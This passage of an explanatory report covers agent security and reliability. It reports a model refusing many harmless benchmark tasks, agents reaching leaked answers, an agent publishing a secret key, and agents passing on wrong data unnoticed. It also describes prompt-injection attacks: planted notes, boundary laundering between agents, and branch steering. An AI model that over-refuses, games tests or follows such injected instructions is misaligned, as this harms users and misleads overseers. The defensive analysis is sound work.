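An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. The look-up returns the order, including the hostile note, and the interpreter stores it under the name `order`. The planning model never receives the record, so the note can't make it add a payment. In this plan no model reads the note, because the program takes the price directly from the price field.

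Now suppose the shop's database returns each order as a single block of text. The plan has to use the quarantined model to extract the amount the customer paid, and the note might cause the model to return £500. The interpreter doesn't detect the error, but it tags every value with its sources and who may read it, and a value calculated from others inherits their tags. The £500 therefore carries a tag showing that it came from text a customer could edit.

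Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the shop's policy for that tool. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these policies as small Python functions that receive the call, its arguments and their tags, and return "allow" or "deny" with a reason. The shop's refund policy could reject any amount that came from editable text. Its email policy could reject any recipient who isn't allowed to read the order, which would stop the agent from sending the customer's details elsewhere on the note's instructions.

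CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, which suits a personal assistant better than a shop's agent. A customer could ask for a £500 refund, and the planning model might write that amount into the program. The agent would be doing what its user asked, without having been hijacked. The shop would still need a policy that takes the refund limit from its payment records and ignores any figure the customer supplies.

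Writing such policies is a burden. The CaMeL paper, which Willison quotes, says prompt injection is still not fully solved, partly because users have to specify and maintain policies. Willison shares this concern and hopes for good default policies and a clear interface.

### How much usefulness CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with comparable task performance. Newer tests found a larger drop in performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided the AgentDojo tasks among several agents, with one in charge. They also used AssetOpsBench, in which agents answer questions about industrial equipment. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with no attack present.

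| Model | AgentDojo tasks, unprotected | With CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, unprotected | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 87.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 88.4 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 75.9 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 64.3 | 20.5 |

Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that stronger models cope better with the restrictions. The GPT results support this, since GPT-5.5 lost 13 and 5 percentage points while GPT-4.1 lost 40 and 17. Fable 5 fits less well, as it lost 21 points on AssetOpsBench, about as many as the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most scores have a margin of error of 6 to 10 points because there were only 97 and 112 tasks.

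Another cause of Fable 5's low scores on the AgentDojo tasks is that it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. That count apparently includes refusals across the different setups, since the model completed 67 tasks without protection. The researchers suspect that it associated the test with attacks. If so, its own caution also reduced the useful work it did. With the refused tasks excluded, its score fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

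The table may understate how much a full CaMeL system would hinder an agent's work, because the researchers tested it without data policies. Strict policies would block some legitimate actions or send them to a person.

Most of the failures occurred because the agent had to plan before seeing any results. An ordinary agent can look up an order, find that another seller supplied it, and contact that seller. A CaMeL agent can do this only if its plan includes that possibility. The planning model also needs the format of every result in advance, so the researchers added format descriptions to the tools. They consider this a modest, one-time job, but a shop would have to repeat it whenever a tool changed.

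Some tasks can't be planned this way. If a manager tells the agent to "do whatever the attached returns form says", the required steps are in the untrusted text. The agent can either follow the form's instructions or leave the task unfinished.

CaMeL also can't correct false data. A price from the shop's own database is tagged as trusted even if the record is out of date. CaMeL may make such errors harder to catch, because its planning model never sees what the tools return. In several AssetOpsBench runs, one agent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a different machine or period, and the agent in charge carried on without noticing. A defence against attackers can therefore make an agent less robust to silent faults, unless the plan includes checks for them.

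### Several agents and whole computers

Protecting each agent separately is not enough when agents give each other instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three CaMeL agents: one in charge, one that queried a database and one that sent messages. The user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the same data to an outside email address.

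The agent in charge included the summary, with the planted instruction still in it, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent trusted the whole request because it came from its user, and sent the data to both Julie and the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove it is possible in any such system with at least two agents and one untrusted tool, if agents can pass tool results to each other in their instructions.

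The multi-CaMeL extension sends instructions and data separately. For example, the agent in charge might tell a messaging agent to "send the provided text to the recipient" and attach a summary as a value that the messaging agent's planner can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool.

Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Each model faced 949 attempts in each setup. Moving from CaMeL in each agent to multi-CaMeL reduced the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks completed by a further 7 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 13 for GPT-4.1. The attacks came from a fixed set, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, so the test can't show how well either defence would work against an attacker who adapts.

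The stronger evidence for CaMeL is its design, because the planning model can't follow instructions in text it never receives. But that protection depends on the interpreter working correctly, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite an analysis that found it can miss indirect influences. For example, a plan might set "approved" to "no" and change it to "yes" only if a note mentions a manager. If the note doesn't, the "no" may keep its trusted tag even though it depends on the note. The current multi-CaMeL has the same flaw.

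Agents that control a mouse and keyboard are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. A separate model looks at the screen and answers the program's queries. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that did not run.

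On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Foerster and colleagues report pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, so these results give little indication of how often a single attempt would work.

Attackers can still influence which branch the program takes. The researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because its plan included dealing with cookie notices. They call this branch steering. Data policies help little, because a click at the same position might close a notice on one page and delete a file on another. Comparing the screen with the page's code, or consulting a second model, makes the attack harder, but both checks can fail. For computer use, CaMeL can guarantee that the agent stays within its plan, but it still depends on a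 model to read the screen correctly.

### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL normally checks each call just before it happens. If the shop's email policy blocks the last step of a task, the refund has already gone out. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. It converts the program into a map of every path the agent could take and uses a model checker, software that searches all the paths for violations. One of its rules, adapted to refunds, is:

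$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{refund}\Rightarrow\neg(\text{recipient tainted}\lor\text{amount tainted})\big)$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path", and "tainted" means that a value came from an untrusted source. The rule therefore forbids any path in which untrusted text supplies a refund's recipient or amount. Other rules can require a later step, such as a confirmation email after every refund. CaMeL's policies can't easily express such rules because they check one call at a time.

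If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns an example path that breaks it, and the planning model uses this to repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects safe plans. It also can't check values that exist only once the agent is running, such as the price of the kettle, so CaMeL's ordinary checks are still necessary.

### What products use

By late 2026, products mostly combined trained models with simpler limits than CaMeL's. Atlas launched in October 2025 with a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's account credentials, and a Watch Mode to keep the user in control on sensitive sites (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI recommends the logged-out mode whenever a task doesn't need the user's accounts.

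Other products use sandboxes, which restrict the files and network connections an agent can reach. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can run each session's tool calls in a separate container, according to the security company Sophos. Users have to turn this on, and OpenClaw's documentation warns that it is "not a perfect security boundary". A sandbox also doesn't stop an agent from misusing the actions it permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which considers how businesses could use CaMeL, points out that if a sandbox allows email, a hijacked agent can still send out secrets in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message because it tracks where the contents came from.

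There is little public evidence of products that use CaMeL's full separation, and the published results come from benchmarks. CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, which still makes it hard to prove in advance where data can flow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* identifies this as a practical obstacle and suggests a stricter language with the tags built in. Separation seems easiest to adopt for narrow, repetitive jobs such as refunds, where the shop can anticipate most of the steps and knows which payments it would never want to make.

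## What tool-use benchmarks measure and where their scores mislead

Claims about how well agents use tools mostly rest on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an agent succeeded. The rule can matter as much as the tasks. In the cracked kettle example, one benchmark might check that the agent wrote the right refund call, and another that £38 reached the right card. A third might give most of the marks to an agent that completed every other step but never issued the refund.

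### What counts as success

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard tests the narrowest skill, which is writing a correct function call. It gives a model a request and a list of functions, then compares the model's call with the accepted answers. In the kettle example, the model would have to choose the refund tool and supply order number 4417 and the amount, £38. The first two versions of the benchmark stop after a single exchange, while the third includes conversations of several turns. Tian and colleagues describe correct calls as necessary but not sufficient for reliable tool use. "Necessary" is a little strong for a whole task, because an agent can make a bad call, read the error and correct it.

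Tests with simulated users check the result instead. The shop and airline tasks of Yao and colleagues have grown into τ³-bench, which the customer-service company Sierra maintains. The agent still succeeds if the database ends up correct, however clumsy the conversation. An intermediate version, τ²-bench, added tasks in which the customer also has tools, such as the settings on a phone that the agent is helping to fix.

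The newest text tasks, τ-Banking, spread a bank's rules over 698 documents. To handle a disputed payment, an agent may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. At the launch in 2026, the best model completed about 25% of the tasks. When the developers gave it exactly the documents it needed, it completed 40% and still failed the other 60%. Trouble finding documents therefore explains only about a fifth of its original failures.

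Other benchmarks connect an agent to dozens of services at once. MCP-Atlas compares the agent's final answer with a list of facts it should contain, while Toolathlon runs a script that inspects the services afterwards. Checking the answer works for research questions, but confirming that a refund went through requires inspecting the service. Scores are still low on business tasks that span several systems. On SnorkelRevOps, which covers sales and revenue operations, the best model succeeded on 18.4% of single attempts, according to a November 2026 listing on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page.

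Computer-use benchmarks give the agent a whole machine. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, has 108 tasks, such as filing an expenses claim. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The agent works on a real desktop with copies of 31 online services, including email and banking. In some tasks, a new message arrives halfway through and changes what the agent has to do. In Terminal-Bench, the agent works at a command line, mostly on software, and a program checks the final state of the machine.

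The next table gives the best scores on several of these tests. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) copies the official results for a corrected version of the original OSWorld. For *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), Vals AI ran the listed models in one harness, while Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists each model with a named harness, often one from the model's maker. The τ-Banking score comes from *news*, a page of updates by Barres, one of the τ-bench developers.

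| Benchmark | Best score | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench customer service, by text | About 85% | May | Sierra |
| τ-Banking | 37.4% | May | Barres |
| OSWorld-Verified | 90.2% | August | Yutori |
| OSWorld 2.0, full completion | 44.3% | November | Snorkel AI |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.6% | October | Vals AI |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 64.8% | October | Snorkel AI |

Scores on OSWorld-Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the older τ-bench tasks are near their ceilings, so these benchmarks no longer separate the leading models well. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score less than half a point apart on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

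Benchmark developers respond with harder versions, which makes scores hard to compare over time. According to Terminal-Bench, the same model, Claude Fable 5, scored 83.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 33.8% on version 3.0 and 44.5% on version 4.0.

Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench mostly repairs version 3.0. The developers removed eight of the 74 tasks, fixed 19 others and gave agents eight hours for every task. Even if Fable 5 had failed all eight of the removed tasks, dropping them would have raised its score only to about 38%. The rest of the increase presumably came from the repairs, the longer time limit and chance. The developers now change the first digit of the version number when everyone must run the tasks again, and the second when regrading the old runs is enough.

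### Full and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 checks each task at about 27 points on average and reports two scores. *RSIAgent* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, writes them out. If $s_i$ is the share of the marks an agent earns on task $i$, and there are $N$ tasks, then

$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{Full} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i=1\}.$$

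The second formula counts only tasks that earn full marks. An agent that opened the right order, calculated the right amount and then sent the money to the wrong card would earn a good partial score but zero for full completion.

In June 2026, the best model on OSWorld 2.0 was Claude Opus 4.8, which completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. In September, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Comparing that with Opus 4.8's 20.6% would wrongly suggest that the best score had risen three and a half times. Even the two partial scores are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI ran Astra on the offline part of a later release, which has 82 tasks, according to Steel.dev, a company that tracks published results.

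Steel.dev lists no full-completion score for Astra. Two other entries with partial scores of about 73% are Claude Opus 5, which fully completed 33% of tasks, and an agent from Simular, which fully completed 28%. Astra's full-completion rate may be close to those, although the task sets differ.

Results from the paper and the Snorkel AI leaderboard show that the two scores can also rank systems differently. The last column gives the average partial score on tasks the agent did not finish.

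| Model and effort setting | Full | Partial | Unfinished tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 36.9% | 68.9% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 33.3% | 73.1% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | 44.3% | 77.7% | 60% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 earned almost the same partial credit, but Opus 4.7 finished 40% more tasks. Partial credit helps developers distinguish an agent that nearly finished from one that did nothing. The completion rate is a better guide for someone who wants to delegate the work, because a person would still have to find out what is missing from a half-filed expenses claim.

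Cost per finished task is also a more realistic measure than cost per attempt. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt but about $350 per finished task, while GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per attempt and $196 per finished task. These figures don't include the cost of checking which attempts succeeded.

The leaderboard's top score of 44.3% is uncertain. Snorkel AI lists a second result for Opus 5 at maximum effort, 31.4%, without explaining the difference. Part of the gap may come from differences in tasks and grading between the benchmark's two releases. The higher score may also leave out some tasks, since no whole number of tasks out of 108 gives exactly 44.33%, but 43 out of 97 does. If it comes from a single run that left out 11 tasks, counting them as failures would lower it to 39.8%. *RSIAgent* took this stricter approach, scoring one of its own tasks as zero when it failed during setup.

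### How the harness changes the score

An agent benchmark tests a model together with a harness, and the harness can greatly affect the score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. When OpenAI launched Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation reported on the same day that the model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

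The higher score is more useful to a company that will run Astra with OpenAI's features. A company that wants to put a model into its own harness learns more from the lower one, because the 37-point difference may not carry over to that harness.

The differences on Terminal-Bench 2.1 are smaller but can still change rankings. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness. Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. GPT-5.5 therefore led by 0.3 points when each model ran in its maker's harness but trailed by 2.2 points when both ran in Terminus 2, though both gaps are within the margins of error. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) also gives GPT-5.5 scores of 88.0%, which OpenAI reported, and about 81%, which Anthropic measured in a third harness. A table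 that mixes such figures can put a model ahead or behind by up to ten points even though the model is the same.

A small change to the harness can affect an agent's score. On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of tasks when it could make one tool call at a time and 18.2% when it could send several together. Batching roughly halved the number of times it stopped to look at the screen.

### Errors that make scores too low

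Many benchmark errors cause good work to be scored as failure, which tends to lower the scores of competent agents. A Princeton team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench and listed what was wrong with the other 24. Some answer keys contained mistakes, such as the wrong passenger details. Some tasks were ambiguous, and others asked for something impossible because the date had passed.

A few of the answer keys contradicted the airline's policy. One, for instance, required the agent to cancel a flight that the policy did not allow it to cancel. Such errors are worse than random ones because an agent can pass by breaking the policy and fail by following it, so the less trustworthy of two agents could score higher. Sierra has since corrected tasks in τ³-bench with help from outside auditors, including a team at Amazon.

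*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, or 31%. In nine tasks, software downloaded from the internet had changed since the developers built the test (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Eight allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid solution. Others had instructions that did not match their tests, such as a task that asked for one database language but was tested for another. After the repairs, scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, so the old scores had understated what agents could do. The order of the 19 agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 means an identical order), so the old scores were still a fairly good guide to which agents were better.

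In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models judged every run, and people reviewed 104, including every run on which the models disagreed. The researchers concluded that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with an uncertainty range of about 10% to 22%. In 16 of these 23 runs the agent had done the task, and in the other seven the task was impossible. One OSWorld task, for example, called for the battery level of a machine with no battery.

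Dong and colleagues sampled only runs that had been marked as failures. They found no wrong verdicts among 24 from WorkArena, which checks records in business software, but ten among 57 from OSWorld. In eight of those ten, the agent had found a valid solution that the checker did not recognise. If 8 in 57 of the failures of an agent scoring 60% were also valid solutions, its real success rate would be about 66%. This assumes that none of its passes were wrong.

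Grading errors matter most when scores are close to 100%. If 5% of the tasks in a benchmark reject every correct answer, half the failures of an agent that scores 90% are caused by faulty grading. The last few points on OSWorld-Verified may therefore depend more on its checkers than on the agents' ability.

### Errors that make scores too high

Leaked answers have the opposite effect. While auditing its own harness, Princeton University found three ways in which agents could reach the answers to GAIA, a set of research questions:

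- The file with each question also contained the answer. The harness gave the agent only the question, but the agent could open the folder where the file was stored.
- The names of folders with attachments included the word "GAIA", which told the agent that it was taking a known test.
- Copies of the questions and answers were online, and in many cases the agent went straight to one.

The team removed the answers from the files, changed the folder names and blocked the main sites that host copies. It also found faults that had lowered scores. Missing software made the agent fail every task with Excel spreadsheets, and the agent could read files but had no matching way to write them. The harness had made some scores too high and others too low, and nobody could have known the net effect from the totals.

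Agents also found solutions to Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks on the internet, which they can access during the test because many tasks require it. Terminal-Bench now gives such runs a score of zero and requires a full record of every run that passes. Catching these runs depends on someone reading the records, so the policy works better for an official leaderboard than for scores that companies report themselves.

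Weak checkers can pass bad work too. SWE-bench gives agents real bugs to fix from open-source projects and runs tests on their fixes. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks in which agents apply written policies, reports that earlier researchers added more tests and found incorrect fixes that SWE-bench had accepted.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 of these bugs that people had checked, can be too low or too high. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected some correct fixes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Such tests lower scores. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores.

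Claude Mythos 5 nevertheless scored 95.5%, as R&D World reported in June 2026, so it failed only 22 or 23 of the 500 problems. Even if all those failures were among the 82 problems with faulty tests, it still passed about 60 of the 82. It may have guessed what the tests required, or it may have partly remembered the original fixes, and the score doesn't show which. Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind in which OpenAI has also found faults.

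Developers can add a few points to a score by publishing their best run instead of an average, because results vary between runs. Steel.dev notes that Google's OSWorld 2.0 score for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three runs, while Anthropic's score for Opus 5 is an average of five.

A task score can also leave out harm the agent causes. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site, as the user had asked, along with a secret key in one of the files. In another, an agent saw that the computer had 398 MB of disk space left and still downloaded 372 MB of audio. OSWorld 2.0 reports such side effects separately, and they don't lower either of its two main scores.

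### What a clean score can establish

Suppose the shop is considering an agent that scores 85% on τ-bench's customer-service tasks. If someone has fixed the benchmark's faulty tasks, the score is good evidence that this model, in this harness, can usually look up records, follow a written policy and make the right change when the tools work and the customers are honest.

Tool-use benchmarks usually give agents working tools by design. Tian and colleagues compared their own benchmark, ToolBench-X, with ten others and found that nine of the ten, including τ-bench, τ²-bench and the first three versions of the Berkeley leaderboard, had none of the five kinds of tool fault they study. Developers have good reasons to leave such problems out. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents ample time and computing power so that scores reflect the agent instead of the servers, and OSWorld 2.0 uses copies of websites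 because live ones change and block automated visitors. But the shop's agent will have to work with real servers and live websites. When one search engine failed during a run and the next demanded proof that the visitor was human, Dong and colleagues counted the run as a broken task, which is fair to the agent, but a customer in that situation would still not get an answer.

The simulated customers are also easier than real ones. They may be vague or change their minds, but they don't try to cheat the agent, for example by claiming £500 for a £38 kettle. Even ordinary communication problems lower scores. In an early comparison by Sierra, three voice agents completed between 31% and 51% of the τ-bench tasks with clear audio, and between 26% and 38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. The scores with clear audio did not predict the scores on a noisy line. Many calls failed at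 the start because the agent misheard a name or an email address and couldn't verify the caller. Voice agents have since improved quickly, and the best reached 67% in April 2026.

An average over single attempts is a poor measure of consistency, because agents with the same average can have very different pass^k scores. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* points out that the average also gives a harmless formatting mistake the same weight as a deleted record.

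Low scores on a sound benchmark support firmer conclusions. An agent that completes 37% of banking tasks when every tool works and every customer cooperates is unlikely to do better on similar work with unreliable tools and dishonest customers. If models ran in the same harness on the same version of the test, comparisons between them are also safer than their absolute scores, as the repairs to Terminal-Bench suggest.

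The shop has to test with its own policy and tools to learn its own failure rate. It could replay old refund requests on a copy of its database, run each one several times and compare the payments with what staff did. Princeton University recommends varying such tests, for example by renaming fields, changing the order of results and making some tools fail.

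## Whether agents recover when their tools fail

Tests that deliberately break an agent's tools have produced very different results. In the Princeton study, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy on GAIA when researchers planted faults. When Tian and colleagues planted faults, the best of their twelve models completed 51.3% of tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.0%.

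### Five kinds of fault

ToolBench-X, a benchmark that Tian and colleagues released in June 2026, has 1,106 tasks, such as tracking an order, handling a return or planning bill payments. A language model wrote each task and its tools, then changed the tools to malfunction in one of five ways. Each task still has at least one route to the correct answer, and software ran that route to confirm it. Five reviewers also spent 800 hours checking the tasks.

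| Fault | How it might look in the shop | How the agent could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | The look-up tool's description says pounds, but the tool now returns pence | Work out the real unit from the data |
| Invocation error | The agent sends order number 4417, but the software in between drops it | Notice the missing number and rebuild the request |
| Execution failure | The order service times out | Try again or use another tool |
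| Output drift | The price arrives as "GBP 38.00" inside a longer record | Extract the number |
| Cross-source conflict | The order record says the kettle has been refunded, but the payment record doesn't | Find out which record is incomplete |

Success rates varied widely between the five kinds. The next table shows the percentage of tasks completed by the best model (ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite) and two better-known ones.

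| Fault | Doubao | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output drift | 75.0 | 72.7 | 65.5 | 58.1 |
| Specification drift | 46.8 | 51.8 | 45.4 | 42.3 |
| Execution failure | 45.7 | 35.8 | 33.2 | 32.6 |
| Cross-source conflict | 46.0 | 35.0 | 31.2 | 31.9 |
| Invocation error | 35.3 | 28.3 | 27.2 | 26.0 |

Output drift is probably the easiest fault to recover from because the tool still returns the right value, in a different format. An invocation error is harder to diagnose because the agent's request was correct. But the researchers gave each task a fault that suited its structure, so some of these differences may come from the tasks rather than the faults.

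After the first error, the models called the same tool again in 44% to 76% of runs. Retrying works for a brief outage but not for an outdated description. In almost half of the failed runs, the agent kept calling tools without recovering. Doubao more often failed by stopping early or returning an invalid answer, which accounted for 58% of its failures.

### How much the faults cost

A model might have failed some of these tasks even with working tools. To measure how much the faults lowered scores, Tian and colleagues ran five models on a sample of 200 tasks with and without the faults. The models scored roughly 35 to 50 percentage points higher without them.

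Tool faults roughly halved the success rates of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5.4. Based on the reported gains, GPT-5.4-Mini succeeded about 48.5% of the time with faults and between 93% and 98% without them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded between 42% and 50% of the time with faults and at least 84% without them.

The researchers also had models retry tasks they had failed. Ten more rounds of tool calls, with a record of the failed attempt, raised scores by 3.5 to 11.5 points. A brief description of the fault raised them by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 53.5% with the extra rounds and 77.5% with the description. The researchers conclude that agents can often work around a fault once they know what it is, and that diagnosing it is the main difficulty.

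The comparison probably overstates the value of diagnosis, because the standard instructions limited models without a hint to one retry per failed tool. The hints also came only after the benchmark had marked the first attempt as a failure, whereas a shop often wouldn't know that a refund had gone wrong.

The harness may have lowered all the scores on runs with faults. It allowed ten rounds per task and one tool call per round, which left little room for recovery on tasks that needed five or more tools. Strict grading seems to have mattered less, since the grader's verdicts matched human judgement on 97 of 100 sampled tasks.

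### Why the Princeton agents lost so little

The disagreement remains even when the same model is tested. GPT-5.5 scored 0.95 and 0.97 for robustness on Princeton's two benchmarks. But in *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that the model's success rate fell from 70.0% with working tools to an average of 31.2% across four kinds of fault.

The difference in scoring doesn't explain the gap either. Princeton reports a ratio, while ToolBench-X reports the share of tasks completed. Converted to a ratio, GPT-5.4-Mini's ToolBench-X result would be about 0.5, still far below Princeton's 0.95.

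The choice of scale matters more when comparing models, because ratios can make weak models look more robust. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted faults in existing benchmarks and tested seven models on ten sets of tasks. Scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points. On telecom customer service, MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 91.2% to 71.1%, so the ratio of its score with faults to its score without them was 0.78. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 21.1% to 19.3%, a ratio of 0.91.

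#### How often faults occur

The frequency of faults explains much of the gap. Suppose a share $q$ of runs contains a fault, and a fault ruins a share $\ell$ of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. The ratio of accuracy with faults to accuracy without them is then

$$R = 1 - q\ell.$$

Every ToolBench-X task contains a fault, so $q$, the chance that a run exposes the agent to one, is 1. In Princeton's test, $q$ was only about 0.19 for a run with ten tool calls, because the harness fixed most faults before the agent saw them. An agent that failed in every run where it met a fault would still score 0.81, and one that failed in about a quarter of those runs would score 0.95.

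*Bench2Robust* varied the frequency of faults while keeping the model and tasks the same. The next table shows how Qwen3-4B did on 402 retail customer-service tasks, each with at most five randomly planted faults.

| Chance of a fault per tool call | Tasks completed | Ratio to the score without faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 53.2% | 0.83 |
| 10% | 49.0% | 0.76 |
| 20% | 35.3% | 0.55 |
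| 40% | 21.6% | 0.34 |

The trend is clear, although the top score is an average of five runs and the others are from single runs. The Princeton agents saw faults on about 2% of calls. A straight line between the first two rows gives Qwen3-4B a ratio of about 0.93 at that rate, so even this small model would have looked fairly robust. Most of the *Bench2Robust* results, including the 46.7-point drop, come from the 40% setting, which the researchers describe as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of how often real tools fail.

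#### What kind of fault it is

Zhu and colleagues ran the same 400 tasks under five conditions to compare kinds of fault. In one condition the tools worked normally. In the other four they had a fault that was either visible or silent, and either one-off or permanent. A one-off visible fault might be an error message that goes away on the next call. A silent fault might be a negative stock count in an otherwise normal result. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in each condition.

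| Model | Working tools | One-off visible | Permanent visible | One-off silent | Permanent silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 22.8 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 42.3 | 18.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

Permanent faults caused large drops in performance even though the agents received an error message. To recover from such a fault, an agent must find another way to do the task or, on the simplest tasks, recognise that there isn't one and stop. This helps explain why Kraishan found that agents usually notice explicit errors, while ToolBench-X found that they often fail to recover from them.

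Most of the Princeton faults were visible and could be overcome with a later call. If 19% of runs contained a one-off visible fault, the figures above would give ratios between 0.93 and 1.00, close to Princeton's results. One-off silent faults at the same frequency would give ratios of 0.82 to 0.84. This rough calculation combines results from different tasks and harnesses, but it suggests that Princeton's scores were near-perfect more because the faults were rare and mild than because the agents could recover from any fault.

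*Bench2Robust* seems to contradict the finding that silent faults do more harm. Qwen3-4B completed 6.2% of tasks in which a tool reported a server error and 33.8% of those in which a tool returned a false value. This is probably because a visible fault in this benchmark prevents the call from running, so a necessary action may remain undone. With a silent fault, the action goes ahead and only the information returned to the agent is wrong. For example, the agent can still issue the correct refund when a tool returns the wrong number of loyalty points for a customer. Zhu and colleagues introduced faults into tools that the agent needed for the task.

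#### Noise chosen to do damage

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used another language model to add errors, gaps, false statements and irrelevant text to the results agents received from their tools. They tuned that model's instructions to reduce a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. In separate runs, they made users' requests vague, contradictory or cluttered. The next table shows some of the success rates on τ²-bench.

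| Model | Normal conditions | Disrupted tools | Difficult users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 30% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 61% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | 71% | 48% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 73% | 57% | 65% |

In this study, disrupted tools did more harm than difficult users, whereas Princeton's agents coped better with tool faults than with reworded requests. This supports the explanation that many of Princeton's fault runs contained no fault the agent could see. But because the researchers in this study tuned the disruption to cause failures, the losses are closer to what to expect in bad conditions than in average ones. They also don't measure security, since the disruption wasn't designed to make an agent act for an attacker.

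#### Whether better models recover better

The results are mixed on whether more capable agents are more reliable. GPT-5.2 kept 75% of its success rate when its tools were disrupted, while the older GPT-4.1 kept 54%. Reasoning before acting reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's loss from 23 points to 16, but it didn't help Gemini 2.5 Flash.

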